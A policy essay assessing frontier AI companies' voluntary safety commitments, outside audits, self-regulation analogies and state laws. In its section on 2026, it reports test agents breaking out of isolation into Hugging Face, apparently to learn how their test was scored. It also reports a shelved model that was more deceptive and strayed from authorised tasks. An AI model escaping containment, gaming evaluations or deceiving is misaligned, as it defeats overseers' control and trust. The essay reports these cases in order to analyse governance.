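Some of the most checkable promises come from companies with low overall scores. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored only 10%, but it promises to evaluate its models every three months or when their performance has increased sixfold. Anyone with access to its records could check whether it has done so.

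Stelling and colleagues judged what the companies wrote, not what they did. A company would score well for detailed promises even if it ignored them, and badly if it had excellent private procedures but published only a short document. SaferAI also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that came third, write its framework. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

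Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit promises in its framework, whereas other scorecards also count things such as published safety research. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) instead compares companies' policies with individual measures in the EU code of practice, such as the duty to assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the organisation. That comparison is probably the most useful for a company that has to satisfy the AI Office, though it is less informative about risks that the code leaves to the company's judgement.

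Companies have also begun to write separate documents for regulators, which SaferAI's scores do not cover. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI assessed the company's older voluntary policy because that policy was more comprehensive. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties in Europe and California. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company promises to reconsider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. The interval makes this promise easy to check, but OpenAI could keep it without ever changing a report.

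### How many companies published what they promised

At the latest count, in December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that have signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists those 12 in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. SaferAI assessed the same 12 companies.

It also names six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues include both among the eight companies that did not keep the promise. A more generous reader might credit Samsung and count 13 companies that did.

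The number had already reached 12 by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so it did not grow over the following nine months. The February 2025 deadline may have had some effect, but the companies that missed it apparently felt little pressure to catch up afterward, and nobody had promised to do anything about a company that did not publish.

The Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are all among the six. Chinese developers generally publish little about severe risks. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 had published risk evaluation results. But the other three of the six are based elsewhere, so the problem is not limited to Chinese developers.

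The count may have risen in 2026, because California's requirement to publish a framework took effect on 1 January. The count could also exclude unpublished frameworks. Mistral, for example, could have given one to the AI Office under the EU code without publishing it.

Counting documents is the easiest check and the least informative. Cohere's and Anthropic's frameworks each count as one document, though SaferAI gave Anthropic's more than four times the score it gave Cohere's.

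### Changes after signing

A company can publish a framework on time and weaken it later. The best documented case is xAI, which published a draft framework in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, and the final version in August. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and found that several promises in the draft had become optional in the final version.

In its February draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, it said only that it "may" show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications, which does not let them test a model. xAI also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies to "we may notify", and left out the draft's specific capability thresholds.

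xAI released Grok 4 in July, between the two versions. The company had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it published no model card, the document in which developers usually report them, with the release. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the February draft. xAI did not clearly justify the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4 or for a good reason, such as that they were badly chosen.

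Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026 and explained it at length. Since 2023 it had promised to pause developing more capable models if its safety measures were inadequate. In version 3 of its policy, it dropped the promise to pause alone. The company cited a collective action problem, which usually means that each participant would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone falls behind. If Anthropic paused for a year and its competitors did not, the public would face much the same risk from their models, and Anthropic would have less influence over them.

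That argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023. A promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when pausing would hurt it. METR's policy director called the change more evidence that society is not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI, and feared that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually without anyone deciding it had become too great.

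Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the Seoul commitments require. But if the company will no longer stop unilaterally, its Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky probably doesn't mean what it did in 2024.

Even when a company is open about its policy, frequent revisions can make its commitments difficult to check. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025. Version 3.0 came out in February 2026, and Anthropic issued two more versions in April, another in May and then version 3.4. To check whether Anthropic kept its commitments for a particular model, someone first has to work out which version was in force on the day the model was released.

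A drafter can easily make such changes visible by having the company promise to keep every version online with its dates and to publish a list of changes with the reason for each. The company could also agree that a looser rule takes effect only after, say, 60 days, and never for a model it is already testing. It could then still revise its rules as it learns from experience, but not loosen them for a model after seeing that model's test results.

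### What an outside audit needs

Scorecards rely on what companies publish, but an auditor can also examine unpublished information if the company allows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what this would involve and proposes four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they could benefit if audits became common. The levels are still useful because they show how little a cheap audit can establish.

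| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing turned up no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; anything the company hides |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews, models without safeguards | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
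| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspection of hardware, with several independent teams | The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Wholly new ways of cheating |

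In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the first level was already achievable and the second would become achievable within months if companies invested in protecting their secrets during audits. They thought the third and fourth might be ready in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

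Access matters so much because the risk is often outside the product an auditor is most likely to test. Companies have many models, including unreleased ones that their staff use with wider permissions than any customer has. An auditor could correctly find the public chatbot safe and still miss a dangerous internal system. The public version can also change after the audit, such as when the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. So at the second level, the auditor checks that the model they are testing is the one customers use.

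Companies reasonably worry about leaks, but they can have auditors work on site or on monitored computers, as buyers do when inspecting a firm before a merger. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may. That seems right, because otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding the worst evidence.

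It is hard for an auditor to be independent when the company it audits chooses and pays it, as the White House accord allows. An auditor that depends on one AI company for half its income will hesitate to fail it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. From the third level up, the money should come from somewhere other than the audited company. All the companies could, for example, pay into a fund and let an independent body assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

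The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. In the version of its policy that SaferAI assessed, Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the board had received a report on safeguards without checking whether the safeguards worked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors should be free to choose their own tests, since a company could pick ones it expects to pass.

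Finally, the public has to learn the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and publishing a version without sensitive details. The published version should state what the auditor examined, at which level of assurance, what it concluded and why. It should also say when the conclusion stops being valid, because a single update can make the conclusion misleading within days. The company may correct factual errors before publication but should not influence the conclusion. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

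### Rewriting one clause

Under the White House accord, each of the six signatories is due to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for the audit itself.

A checkable commitment should settle seven things: who acts, what they do, what it covers, what evidence they produce, by when, who checks it, and what happens if they fail. A drafter who wanted an audit at about the second level could replace the clause with this:

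> By 31 December 2026, the company will appoint an outside auditor and publish its name. The auditor must not have earned more than 5% of its revenue from the company in either of the past two years. It will examine every frontier model that the company releases or uses internally between 1 January and 30 June 2027, and decide whether the company followed the 31 December 2026 version of its safety framework and whether the safeguards worked. The company will give the auditor its test logs, incident reports, records of release decisions and versions of each model without safeguards, and will let the auditor interview any staff it chooses. By 30 September 2027, the auditor will publish its finding on each requirement in the framework and list any access that the company refused. By 31 October 2027, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation will state publicly whether the audit met these terms.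 If the audit is late, or the auditor reports a serious failure, the company will not release a more capable model until the auditor confirms that the company has fixed the problem.

The table scores both versions. An element gets 2 points if it is clear, 1 if it is partly there and 0 if it is missing.

| Element | Accord and its deadline | Points | Rewritten clause | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
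| Actor | Six named companies | 2 | The company and its auditor, with separate tasks | 2 |
| Act | Hire an auditor; no promise to finish an audit | 1 | Appoint the auditor, give access, examine, publish | 2 |
| Scope | The company's controls, but no particular models | 1 | Every frontier model released or used in six months | 2 |
| Evidence | None | 0 | Records and models for the auditor, a report for the public | 2 |
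| Date | For hiring only | 1 | For hiring, reporting and checking | 2 |
| Checker | A committee of the company's own board | 1 | A government body, if it agrees | 1 |
| Consequence | None | 0 | No more capable release, unless the company breaks its word | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6 of 14** | | **12 of 14** |

The new clause loses two points because it is still voluntary. The Center has no duty to check anything for the accord, and no one could force a company to hold back a model. Each company would also have to make the last promise separately, since a joint agreement to delay releases could break antitrust law. People could also dispute what "serious" and "more capable" mean, so the auditor would have to define them in advance.

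Holding a company to the 31 December version of its framework prevents it from loosening the framework just before the audit, but does not help if that version is vague. If a company has promised only that it "may" shut a system down, an auditor can never find that it broke the promise. The drafter could therefore add an outside minimum standard, such as the safety and security chapter of the EU code. Four of the accord's six signatories have signed that chapter, but Meta would probably object, because it refused to sign the code.

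Companies might also complain that the clause is too long for a public pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest putting such details in an appendix to keep the pledge readable. Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size, since six audits at about $1 million each would total about $6 million.

Before anyone signs, the drafter can test the wording on two people who had no part in writing it. Each separately judges whether the company kept its promise in the same ten invented cases. In one case, the auditor might publish on time but never receive the test logs. In another, the company might finish a model in June and release it in July. If the two readers often disagree, the clause needs more work. Wang and colleagues' scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of their judgements about the 2023 commitments, when the text could no longer be changed.

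## Judging whether voluntary guidance is enough without law

A company may break even a promise that outsiders can check if breaking it has no consequences. People disagree about where those consequences should come from. Some officials and investors think customers and the ordinary courts already impose them. Others think only new law can, and a third group wants private bodies to do most of the checking, with government able to step in.

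### Voluntary guidance first

Vice President Vance set out the administration's view at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States refused to sign the declaration. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Corporate Knights' *Paris summit shows that progress on AI governance doesn't depend on U.S*. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas describes Vance's main point as the need to shift discussion from AI safety to AI's opportunities.

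By September 2026 several developers were asking for rules. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that Vance felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. He did not say what he thought the companies hoped to gain, but established firms can use strict rules to keep competitors out. He still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules and to "regulate smartly", without falling behind China.

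David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, said fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). When the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, he replied that their companies were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process to replace product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline developers.

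Product liability is binding law, so Sacks's position depends more on the courts than the word "voluntary" suggests. Constantin points out that the EU also relies on product liability. From 9 December 2026, EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person generally has to prove a defect but not carelessness. But liability works only after someone has been harmed, and only if the victim can trace the harm and the company can pay. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

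The best argument for starting with voluntary guidance is that nobody yet knows exactly what the law should require. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that binding law is hard to change once established. A legislature that had fixed a testing method in 2024 might now require tests that models can recognise as tests. Founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event in October were delighted with the White House's approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), but they would bear much of the cost of any rules.

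### Law first

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks the main question is who writes the rules. "Power does not regulate itself," he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*. He wants publicly accountable democratic institutions to write them, rather than the companies that hold the power. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly objects that the White House accord lets the companies decide how far their own oversight extends.

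Critics also doubt that voluntary rules can earn the public's trust. The Federation of American Scientists points out that, officially, only reputation and public scrutiny can push a company to follow a voluntary standard. It cites a 2026 Pew report in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and questions whether soft law is enough to reassure them. But people who doubt the government can regulate AI effectively may not feel much safer once it passes a law.

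Some developers, including Anthropic, have asked for binding rules. A cautious company has a reason to want a law because its competitors would have to be cautious too. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported little urgency in Washington to respond. On the day the companies signed the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

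A law could also protect developers from officials. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* warns that the executive branch could bypass a new statute by sending companies "arbitrary enforcement letters", and recommends that Congress hold export controls on AI to the same standards as the rest of the law. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a company might want such limits. Without a statute, officials can pressure a developer through contracts, blacklists and private requests, and the developer has fewer rules to cite in its defence.

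### Mixtures of guidance and law

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and become stricter only when a company does not cooperate. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid with persuasion at the base. If an AI company missed a deadline for an outside audit, for example, the regulator would first ask why and offer help. If nothing changed, it would issue a formal warning, then a fine, and finally an order to stop offering the model. It would become lenient again once the company cooperated.

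Regulators should be able to resolve most cases through persuasion, at the bottom of the pyramid, because companies know they could face the harsh penalties at the top. Without those penalties, persuasion would be much less effective, since a company could ignore it indefinitely. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, so that a friendly relationship with a company does not lead to the regulator's capture. If a company breaks a promise it made under the White House accord, the federal government can only use persuasion.

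Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the target. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. To notice this, the government would have to measure the results itself, which is hard when the outcome to be prevented is a catastrophe that has never happened.

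Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, would let developers choose whether to be certified. Under his *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the government authorises and oversees private bodies that certify developers. A developer that opts in gets protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Because that protection is worth money, certification may attract companies that would ignore an appeal to their conscience. However, people harmed by such misuse would lose the chance to sue the certified company. Sacks would probably also object, since he does not want an approval process to replace product liability.

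At a G7 meeting in June 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight with the companies through a common process for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. With those changes, the offer would resemble the EU's code of practice.

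### Why companies break promises they would prefer to keep

An example shows what the three groups disagree about. Two companies have each promised not to release a model until outside testers have examined it. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to each company, with company A's listed first.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
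| **A breaks its promise** | 12, 6 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 12 by breaking its own and 10 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 7 by breaking its own and 6 by keeping it. A does better by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both break their promises and get 7 each, although they could have had 10 each by keeping them.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if both companies signed sincerely and want the promise to hold. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause alone, since pausing could have left it in the position of the developer with 6.

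A penalty can change the result if the expected penalty, meaning its size multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking its promise. That gain is 2 if the other company keeps its promise and 1 if it doesn't, so an expected penalty above 2 makes keeping the promise more profitable in both cases. For example, suppose the expected penalty is 3. If the other company keeps its promise, a company gets 9 for breaking its own and 10 for keeping it. If the other company breaks its promise, those payoffs are 4 and 6.

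If only one breach in four led to a penalty, the fine would have to be more than 8. Small fines may achieve very little. If each unit in the table stood for $100 million, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would equal 0.01 units, even if the company were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fines are much larger. If the expected penalty were between 1 and 2, one company would keep its promise and the other would profit from breaking it.

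Reputation can deter a company from breaking its promise, just as a fine can, as Sacks expects. If customers learn of a breach and take away business worth 3, breaking the promise is no longer profitable. But customers must be able to see the breach and have a better company to switch to. If both companies break their promises, customers have no better alternative, and each company loses only 0.5. Each then gets 6.5, which is more than the 6 it would get if it were the only one to keep its promise. Reputation can therefore help preserve good conduct in an industry that already behaves well, but it can do little to improve an industry where every company breaks its promises.

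The example leaves out several things that matter, including that developers release many models and so can punish each other later for breaking a promise. If two companies agree that one broken promise ends their cooperation for good, the first to break a promise gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in every later round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile as long as each company thinks there is at least a 40% chance of another round. A company that expects the next model to decide the race will estimate a lower chance.

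Real companies may also care about safety for its own sake, disagree about whether someone has broken a promise, or face competitors who never signed. The numbers include neither the cost of obeying a badly written law nor the harm to the public. If such a law reduced each company's payoff by 3, both would get 7 by obeying it, no more than if both had broken the promise. That is roughly Vance's worry. But if a dangerous model greatly harmed people outside both companies, a costly law could still be worthwhile for the public.

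### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation on a large scale. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in several industries, found that trade associations imposed them only where the public considered an industry untrustworthy or unsafe.

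In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it didn't set targets for what those practices should achieve. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but no code specified by how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

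King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. This was possible because American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and type. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The program had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and their plants made up about a third of the total.

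Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Afterwards, members improved no faster than non-members, and in one analysis they improved more slowly. That gap disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

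Voluntary programs can suffer from what economists call adverse selection, where the worst companies join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, where members make less effort once they have the benefit of belonging. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, which arises because the whole industry bears much of the harm from one company's failure. King and Lenox compare such a program to a smoke screen because it makes companies look more alike than they are. AI pledges could have the same effect, since all the signatories of the 2023 commitments could claim the same credit even though their compliance scores varied widely.

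Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by almost half over the period, which the program's defenders could cite in its favor. The industry's progress sped up after 1990, though members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest the program may have helped indirectly, by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. It may also have made factories safer in ways the pollution data do not show, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

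By 2002 the association had replaced the program's old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security program that outsiders verify. Nick Basta, who wrote about the industry for a trade magazine, considered the shift to mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable for a program that may have begun as a way to head off regulation. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a government report that credits King and Lenox's research with helping the program improve. A voluntary scheme can therefore become stronger, but here it took more than a decade, and the researchers relied on data that the law required companies to report.

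### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators had more success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit each plant and grade how well the company runs it, and the chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The title refers to the operators' fear that a second serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

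The institute does not publish its grades, so the public cannot use them to pressure an operator. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal regulator, can shut down a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored the institute knew that the commission might step in.

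Operators also had less reason to cheat than AI developers do. There were fewer of them than chemical companies, and most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territory, so a careful operator didn't lose customers to a careless one, and an operator that broke the rules alone gained little. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to recognise bad conduct and have no interest in excusing it.

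It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the institute, because the commission tightened its own rules after the accident. The case is good evidence that an industry body can work well alongside a strong regulator, but we can learn little from it about what such a body could do alone.

### The 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA

People often hold up biologists as an example to AI researchers. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared, for instance, that someone might accidentally create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. No law banned the experiments, but scientists appear to have kept to the pause.

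In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, the California conference centre where AI researchers agreed their own principles in 2017. The 1975 participants decided that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, scientists would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they would postpone a few experiments altogether.

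The agreement was purely voluntary for only about 16 months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines. An institution that broke them could lose its funding. In 1980 the physician Martin Cline tried an unapproved form of gene therapy on two patients abroad, and the NIH later took away some of his grants. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines but generally said they would. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules as scientists found that the risks were smaller than they had feared.

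This is the strongest of the three cases for voluntary guidance, because scientists stopped work before anyone had been hurt or any authority could punish them. They also wrote rules that officials could easily adopt and later loosen. But in 1974 few people stood to get rich from the experiments, and a delay of several months cost a laboratory much less than it would an AI company today. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left some of the hardest questions to others.

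Most AI developers don't depend on federal research grants, but they want government contracts, so purchasing could give governments some of the leverage that the NIH gets from funding. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence.

### AI's own record in 2026

Rost says companies' voluntary commitments govern the most capable AI systems in practice, but are the weakest design of the six arrangements he compared. Events in the summer of 2026 severely tested these commitments.

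In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. In September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu.

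The incidents do not prove that any company broke a particular promise. The 2023 and Seoul commitments covered testing and severe risks, but neither explicitly barred models from breaking into other people's computers during tests. A law could have had the same gap, as the dispute over the EU's research exemption shows. But if the *Times* report is right, people inside OpenAI saw a danger that outsiders could not see, and nobody outside the company could make it respond.

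Voluntary cooperation did help after the incidents. METR published its findings within about a month, and the companies' disclosures let others learn from what happened. Sacks has questioned METR's independence. If he is right, the case for a public investigator is stronger, because the alternative is to rely on the companies' own accounts.

The federal government imposed no sanction, and its main response was the accord, which Basu describes as making self-regulation official policy. California has sued OpenAI, but the six companies that signed the accord would face no federal penalty for breaking it. In the example's terms, the federal part of the expected penalty is close to zero, so nearly all the pressure has to come from reputation, the states, foreign governments and private lawsuits.

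OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is the best recent evidence in favour of voluntary restraint. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. Basu adds that Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

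OpenAI gave up a finished product in a very competitive market, a larger sacrifice than most pledges have visibly required of a company. No regulator is known to have ordered it to. But it made the decision soon after a public scandal, while the European Commission was openly discussing a recall, and California's SB 53 already required the company to follow its own safety framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have done the same without that pressure, or how close the model came to passing. The sacrifice was also fairly short-lived, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

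The decision shows that a developer's internal standards can stop a release, at least when people are watching, but not that they will do so reliably. OpenAI was also free to set its standards lower.

### When voluntary guidance has worked

According to the Tuck School of Business, effective self-regulation usually has three features: pressure from a government or campaign groups, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. The three cases suggest that success also depends on how much a member gains by cheating and whether one member's failure hurts the rest.

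| Condition | Chemical industry, 1990–1996 | Nuclear operators | Recombinant DNA after 1976 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can punish a breach | Not under the program | Yes, by closing a plant | Yes, by cutting grants | Some states and the EU can for legal duties; no federal penalty for breaking the accord |
| Informed people check compliance | No, members assessed themselves | Yes | Partly, through committees at each institution | Partly; outside audits are only beginning |
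| Cheating gains little | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| One failure hurts everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Members can revise the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the NIH | Yes |

AI clearly meets only the last condition, since the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly and developers already have an industry association for safety. Developers share a reputation to some extent, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But customers know the leading companies by name, and a company can gain business when a competitor makes a mistake. There are few leading developers, which should make cheating easier to notice, but Chinese developers and most companies that release open-weight models are outside the accord.

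Independent checking is weak but improving. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The accord's auditors could help if the companies give them enough access. AI still has no equivalent of the pollution data, which let two academics compare thousands of factories without asking the companies' permission.

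The incentive to cheat is the hardest condition to change. A developer that skips a month of testing may win customers, investors and staff from a more careful competitor, and nothing in the accord reduces that reward. Voluntary guidance is therefore unlikely to be enough to make developers keep promises to delay or withhold a profitable model. Companies that fear they are falling behind are the most likely to break such a promise, and the risk to their reputation may not deter them.

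Other promises need less enforcement because keeping them benefits the company too. Developers that warn each other about new attacks all become harder to hack. Publishing a test method takes little effort and lets others improve it. For these promises, the paperwork a law requires might outweigh the safety it adds. Voluntary guidance also makes sense where experts can't yet agree on a good rule, as with the biologists in 1975, provided someone has the authority to make the results binding once they agree.

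## Turning voluntary guidance into enforceable duties

The EU passed its AI law first and then had experts write a code to explain it, whereas American states have mostly started from what companies had already promised. A legislature can require companies to follow their own safety policies. Under laws much older than AI, a state attorney general can also sue over a promise that misled the public, and injured people can cite the industry's guidelines as evidence that a company was careless.

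### Requiring companies to follow their own policies

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company decides most of what it promises on each subject, but is then legally required to keep those promises.

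Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for biological weapons before every release, and the company skips the test. SB 53 doesn't mention such a test, but the company could still face a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was. Only California's attorney general can sue for that penalty.

Most of the law's main duties have a voluntary ancestor.

| Duty under SB 53 | Earlier promise | What the law changed |
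|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with danger thresholds | Seoul commitments, 2024 | The company must follow it or risk a penalty |
| Explain changes to the framework | Seoul commitments, 2024 | The explanation is due within 30 days |
| Report publicly on new models | White House commitments and Hiroshima code, 2023 | Minimum contents, due by the day of release |
| Protect unreleased model weights | White House commitments, 2023 | The company must describe its security practices and follow them |
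| Share information about risks with government | White House commitments, 2023 | Incident reports within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Test models with outsiders | White House commitments, 2023 | The company must disclose how far outsiders took part, but need not use any |

Legislators weakened the rules on outside testing before passing them into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that they added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it from the final text.

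SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments did. A developer may not punish employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections may be among the most useful parts of the law, because often only an employee can tell whether the company ran the tests it promised.

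New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act copies much of SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
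|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Who can add detail | Mostly the legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
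| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and the new office |
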